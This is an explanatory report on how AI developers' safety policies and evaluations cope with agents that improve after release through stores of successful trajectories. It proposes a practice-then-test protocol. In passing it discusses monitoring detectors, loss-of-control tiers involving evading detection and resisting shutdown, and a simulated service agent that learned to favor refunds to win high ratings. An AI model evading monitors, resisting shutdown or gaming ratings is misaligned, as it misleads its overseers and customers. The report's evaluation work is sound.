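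Evaluators can anticipate part of the gain from a store of successful trajectories by giving an agent several attempts at each task, since a store mostly makes an agent more reliable at tasks it can already sometimes do. Repeated attempts don't reveal the whole gain, because in Song and colleagues' GitLab example, a store let the agent solve tasks that it had failed in every attempt without one.

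Self-improvement matters most to the assessment when a model scores just below a threshold, and such cases are becoming more common. Anthropic (2026) writes in the history of its safety policy that it is increasingly difficult to confidently rule out that its models have reached one of its thresholds for automating AI research, and that doing so takes more subjective judgement than the company would like.

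### Products that already learn between sessions

Some released products already keep this kind of experience. IBM's assistant CUGA stores lessons from past tasks, and the coding harnesses OpenCode and Claude Code carried experience from one game to the next in Li and colleagues' tests. Claude Opus 5 learned more in Claude Code than in OpenCode, so two people testing the same model in different harnesses could reach different conclusions about how fast it learns.

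A product's memory may hold facts about the user, such as the name or preferences a chat assistant remembers, or records of how to do things. In Wei and colleagues' comparison, systems built to recall facts from conversations did little to improve agents' success. An evaluator therefore needs to know which kind of memory a product has.

### When a company's own rules call for a new test

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a similar purpose. Neither has a rule specifically for experience that an agent gathers after release. The table shows how their general rules would apply to it.

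| Event | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Release of a significantly more capable model | An analysis of its risks | Capability tests before release |
| A memory feature added to an existing model | No separate trigger | New tests if the feature could bring the model to a threshold and makes the old assessment inapplicable |
| A store that grows in use | No separate trigger | No separate trigger |
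| Passage of time | A report every three to six months | Reassessment as methods of getting the most out of models improve |

Anthropic's regular Risk Reports cover every model the company has released, so an older model is reviewed again even if nobody has retrained it. But the company's policy doesn't require new tests for a model whose weights haven't changed. The extra reports between the regular ones also depend on a new model. One is required when Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those already analyzed, or finds that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

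An earlier version of Anthropic's policy came closer to covering a growing store of trajectories. From October 2024, it called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated "post-training enhancements". Better harnesses and prompts could count as enhancements, and a store arguably could too. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, and the current version mentions this rule only in its list of past changes.

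OpenAI's rule on "significant new features" could apply when a company switches on a memory feature. It is less suited to the months that follow, because the agent improves gradually and there is no new deployment to assess. In unclear cases, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, decides whether the framework applies.

A second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), comes closer to dealing with the problem. It explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the EU. When OpenAI accepts a model's remaining risk, it also records foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for doing so might no longer hold. These could sensibly include customers' agents accumulating thousands of successful attempts. According to Blockport's news report *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI also commits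 to reconsidering its reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It must revise them if further training changes a model's capabilities or if new integrations increase the risk.

OpenAI's most recent proposals focus on training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. This would catch dangerous changes to the weights earlier, but it would not cover an agent that learns through its prompt, since that learning involves no such run.

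Monitoring an agent while it works avoids this limitation because it doesn't depend on an old test result. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. After deciding on August 7 that its Astra models might have critical cyber capabilities, OpenAI extended this monitoring to all use of Astra with tools. It estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computation as the activity being monitored. Monitoring can reveal that an agent is doing something dangerous, but it doesn't measure what the agent has become able to do. OpenAI also announced that it would revise its Preparedness Framework.

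### Getting the most out of a model during a test

Elicitation is the effort evaluators make to bring out a model's full ability. If they use a poor prompt or harness, they may conclude that the model can't do something its users will soon get it to do.

Anthropic acknowledged in 2024 that some of its evaluations had left out even basic methods, such as letting the model reason step by step or picking the best of several answers. It judged the risk of seriously underestimating its models' capabilities to be low and began tracking such gaps. The main text of its current policy has no specific requirements for elicitation, but it commits the company more generally to putting significant effort into investigating the case for risk.

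Evaluations under OpenAI's framework are meant to approximate everything a capable adversary could get out of the model. Testers use the highest settings, a version of the model that rarely refuses, and the best available scaffolds (the harness and other software around the model). OpenAI treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", because scaffolds keep improving.

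If an agent keeps a growing store of its successful trajectories, its score with an empty store is a lower bound on what it may do later. That score doesn't show how much better the agent could get. If the best available scaffold includes a store, testing it empty defeats much of its purpose, so the evaluator would have to let the agent practise first.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI contains the requirement most relevant to memory. According to the summary in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the Code must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation that matches both the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the developer's expected context of use. The examples include scaffolding, tools, fine-tuning, prompt engineering and extra computation during the test, but not experience from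 earlier tasks. Even so, if a developer expects customers to run its model in a product that learns between sessions, testing it only without memory would hardly match the expected use.

The institute also compared eight developers' practices in late 2025. It found, for example, reports of pass@5 results on tests of weapons knowledge. Testing five independent attempts captures some of what a store of successful trajectories would add, but not what an agent would learn from one attempt and use in the next.

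It is harder to settle who is responsible for the assessment. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) treats evaluation as a task for a model's whole lifecycle, which should include the time after release. But the chapter applies to companies that provide the most capable models, not to AI systems built on them, and a customer who grows a store of trajectories has built part of such a system. The provider must therefore assess risk for a model whose store it may not have. The chapter places no duty on the customer who holds that store.

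The Code is one way to comply with the EU's AI Act, and developers may choose another. The European Commission plans to begin enforcement on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

METR, a research organization that evaluates what AI systems can do autonomously, has turned the Code into a template that companies can adapt. In the November 2025 version (METR, 2025), a company defines points during development and deployment at which it will run a light or full evaluation. One of these points could be when an agent's store of trajectories reaches a certain size. The template also calls for state-of-the-art elicitation, safety margins and open-ended testing for unexpected behavior. It is mainly a guide to the Code's requirements, and METR notes in an earlier version (METR, 2025) that the text doesn't necessarily represent its view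 of an ideal framework.

### What companies count as AI self-improvement

Both companies have thresholds for AI self-improvement, but these refer to something much larger than a store of examples. OpenAI defines the category as the ability to accelerate AI research, including by increasing the system's own capability. A model reaches the "High" level if its effect, relative to how OpenAI researchers worked in 2024, equals giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. Signs of this would be an agent that outperforms human research scientists, or progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months, so that an advance like the one from the o1 model to o3 took about four weeks.

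Anthropic's threshold for automated research can also be met in two ways. Its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or the pace of AI progress could double, plausibly because of automation, with further acceleration likely. Doubling means fitting two years of progress into one. If compute and algorithmic efficiency each normally improved threefold in a year, the combined yearly gain would be 3 × 3 = 9 times. At double the pace, the yearly gain would be 9 × 9 = 81 times.

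These definitions are difficult to apply. Anthropic acknowledges this about its own definition, which it revised in July 2026, partly to make clear that a constant or slowing rate of progress would not count. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that about three years' worth of progress could accumulate before the fivefold sign in OpenAI's definition appeared. It also objects that OpenAI itself judges whether the line has been crossed and hasn't defined a "generational improvement". It proposes instead that development stop once independent measurements show that a model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person two months.

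Traj-Bootstrap improves itself in a literal sense, but it doesn't do AI research and is far from any of these thresholds. A store of successful trajectories could still affect whether a research agent reaches one. New employees usually work better after a few months with a company's code, and the same may be true of an agent that keeps its successful experiments. If evaluators test such an agent with an empty store, they may underestimate how much of a researcher's job it can do.

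OpenAI's tiers for loss of control could be more sensitive to a store of trajectories. The second tier includes, for example, a model that "reliably completes complex end-to-end software projects", and a store tends to make an agent more reliable on familiar kinds of work. The tier also involves the ability to evade detection, which more practice at ordinary tasks does not necessarily improve.

### Measuring what an agent can become

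An evaluation can include learning without much new machinery:

1. Collect a large set of tasks and divide it at random into practice tasks and held-out tasks.
2. Test the agent on the held-out tasks with an empty store, or with only its seed examples.
3. Let the agent work through n practice tasks and save what it learns.
4. Freeze the store and test the agent on the held-out tasks again.
5. Continue from the unfrozen store to 2n tasks, then 4n, and test a frozen copy each time.
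6. Report the level, which is the success rate at each checkpoint, and the slope, which is the change in that rate per practice task.

The level shows what the agent can do now, and the slope shows how quickly that result may go out of date. Agents can rank differently on the two measures. In Li and colleagues' games, Gemini 3.7 Flash averaged 39.9 and gained 10.7 points, while Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 35.6 and gained 15.7. If each agent's middle-episode scores were halfway between its early and late scores, Gemini's lead shrank from about 7 points to 2 in five or ten episodes.

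Doubling the number of tasks between checkpoints makes sense because the gains from a store shrink as it grows. An evaluator can stop when another doubling improves performance by less than the margin of error. The same reasoning suggests retesting a released agent when its store has doubled or its owner has imported someone else's store. Retesting on a fixed date could be too late for a busy agent and would be unnecessary for an idle one.

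The choice of practice tasks largely determines the result. The EU Code's two standards suggest building two stores of trajectories. One would contain ordinary customer tasks, to match expected use. The other would contain tasks close to the dangerous ones, because someone planning misuse would choose practice tasks carefully. If only the second store raises the score, general use is less of a concern than deliberate preparation.

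An agent that refuses the practice tasks has no successes to save, so its store stays empty and its slope looks flat. When testing for dangerous capabilities, the evaluator should therefore use a version that rarely refuses, both during practice and in the final test. The safety tests described earlier should use the ordinary version with the same frozen store.

External evaluators often have limited access to the models they test, but they can build a store of successful trajectories with only ordinary use of the model, enough time and a budget. For short web tasks the cost is small, about $3 for 100 practice tasks at Ye and colleagues' costs for WebArena. Tasks that take an agent many hours would cost far more, and repeating the practice three times with different task orders would triple the cost.

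### An agent that passes the threshold later

Suppose a developer has decided that an agent needs stronger safeguards once it can solve 50% of a certain kind of task, and the evaluators have 400 held-out tasks. These numbers are invented.

| Practice tasks completed | Held-out tasks solved | Success rate | Slope since the last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180 | 45% | – |
| 50 | 196 | 49% | 0.08 points per task |
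| 100 | 208 | 52% | 0.06 points per task |
| 200 | 216 | 54% | 0.02 points per task |

A single evaluation before practice would put the agent below the threshold. It scores 45% on 400 tasks, with a standard error of 2.5 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 40% to just under 50%. After 100 practice tasks, however, the agent scores 52% with no change to the model's weights.

It is uncertain whether the agent has passed 50%, because the interval around 52% runs from 47% to 57%. The evaluators would need about 2,500 held-out tasks for a true rate of 52% to be two standard errors above 50%.

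It is much clearer that the agent has improved. Suppose 60 tasks were solved only with the store and 32 only without it. The gain is then 28 tasks, or 7 points. By the paired formula given earlier, its standard error is

√((0.15 + 0.08 − 0.07²) / 400) = 0.024,

so the gain is about three standard errors.

The developer has to decide what to do with a score that is probably, but not certainly, above the threshold. OpenAI reports that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule this out. By that standard, this agent needs the stronger safeguards. Arguably it already needed them after 50 tasks, when the interval around 49% included the threshold.

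A developer that can't grow a store for every model could set a safety margin instead. If 100 practice tasks typically add 7 points, a score of 43% with an empty store should prompt the same response as 50% with a full one. This agent would have triggered that response on the first day. A fixed margin could be too small if the next model learns faster. Anthropic's early policy had a similar margin, a sixfold buffer between a model and the next threshold. The company dropped it in 2024 because it found the science of evaluation too immature to determine how large the buffer should be. Measuring how quickly several models improve with practice would give such a margin some basis.

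The evaluators should also give the agent with the empty store several attempts at each task. If it solved 52% within three attempts, they could have got the same warning from a test that takes much less work. If it stayed at 46%, the agent must have learned something from the store that it could not have gained by retrying.

### Learning without people and choosing goals without people

In reports on self-improving agents, "autonomous" can mean that an agent learns without help or that it decides what to do. A steep slope shows only the first. The systems described earlier differ in how much they leave to people.

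| System | Who sets the goal | Who chooses the practice | What judges success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traj-Bootstrap | People | People | The environment |
| RSIAgent | People | The system | The system |
| Voyager, while exploring | The system | The system | Another copy of the model |

Voyager goes furthest, but it chooses goals only inside a video game, and only because its designers built it to.

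In 2025, OpenAI split the Model Autonomy category in its framework into three, the first of which is self-improvement. The second, long-range autonomy, is the ability to carry out a long series of actions toward a serious harm without human direction. The third, autonomous replication and adaptation, covers surviving, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources, either on instruction or on the model's own initiative. An agent could improve quickly with experience and show no sign of this third ability. OpenAI tracks only self-improvement as a full risk category and is still researching the other two.

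An evaluator can test whether an agent chooses its own goals by giving it time, permissions or resources beyond what its task requires and recording what it does with them. Running the test with an empty store and again with a full one would show whether experience changes the result. It might, because a store can change what an agent pursues even if the agent never chooses a new goal. The simulated service agent that came to favor refunds still had the job of helping customers, but it had learned from its records to aim for high ratings.
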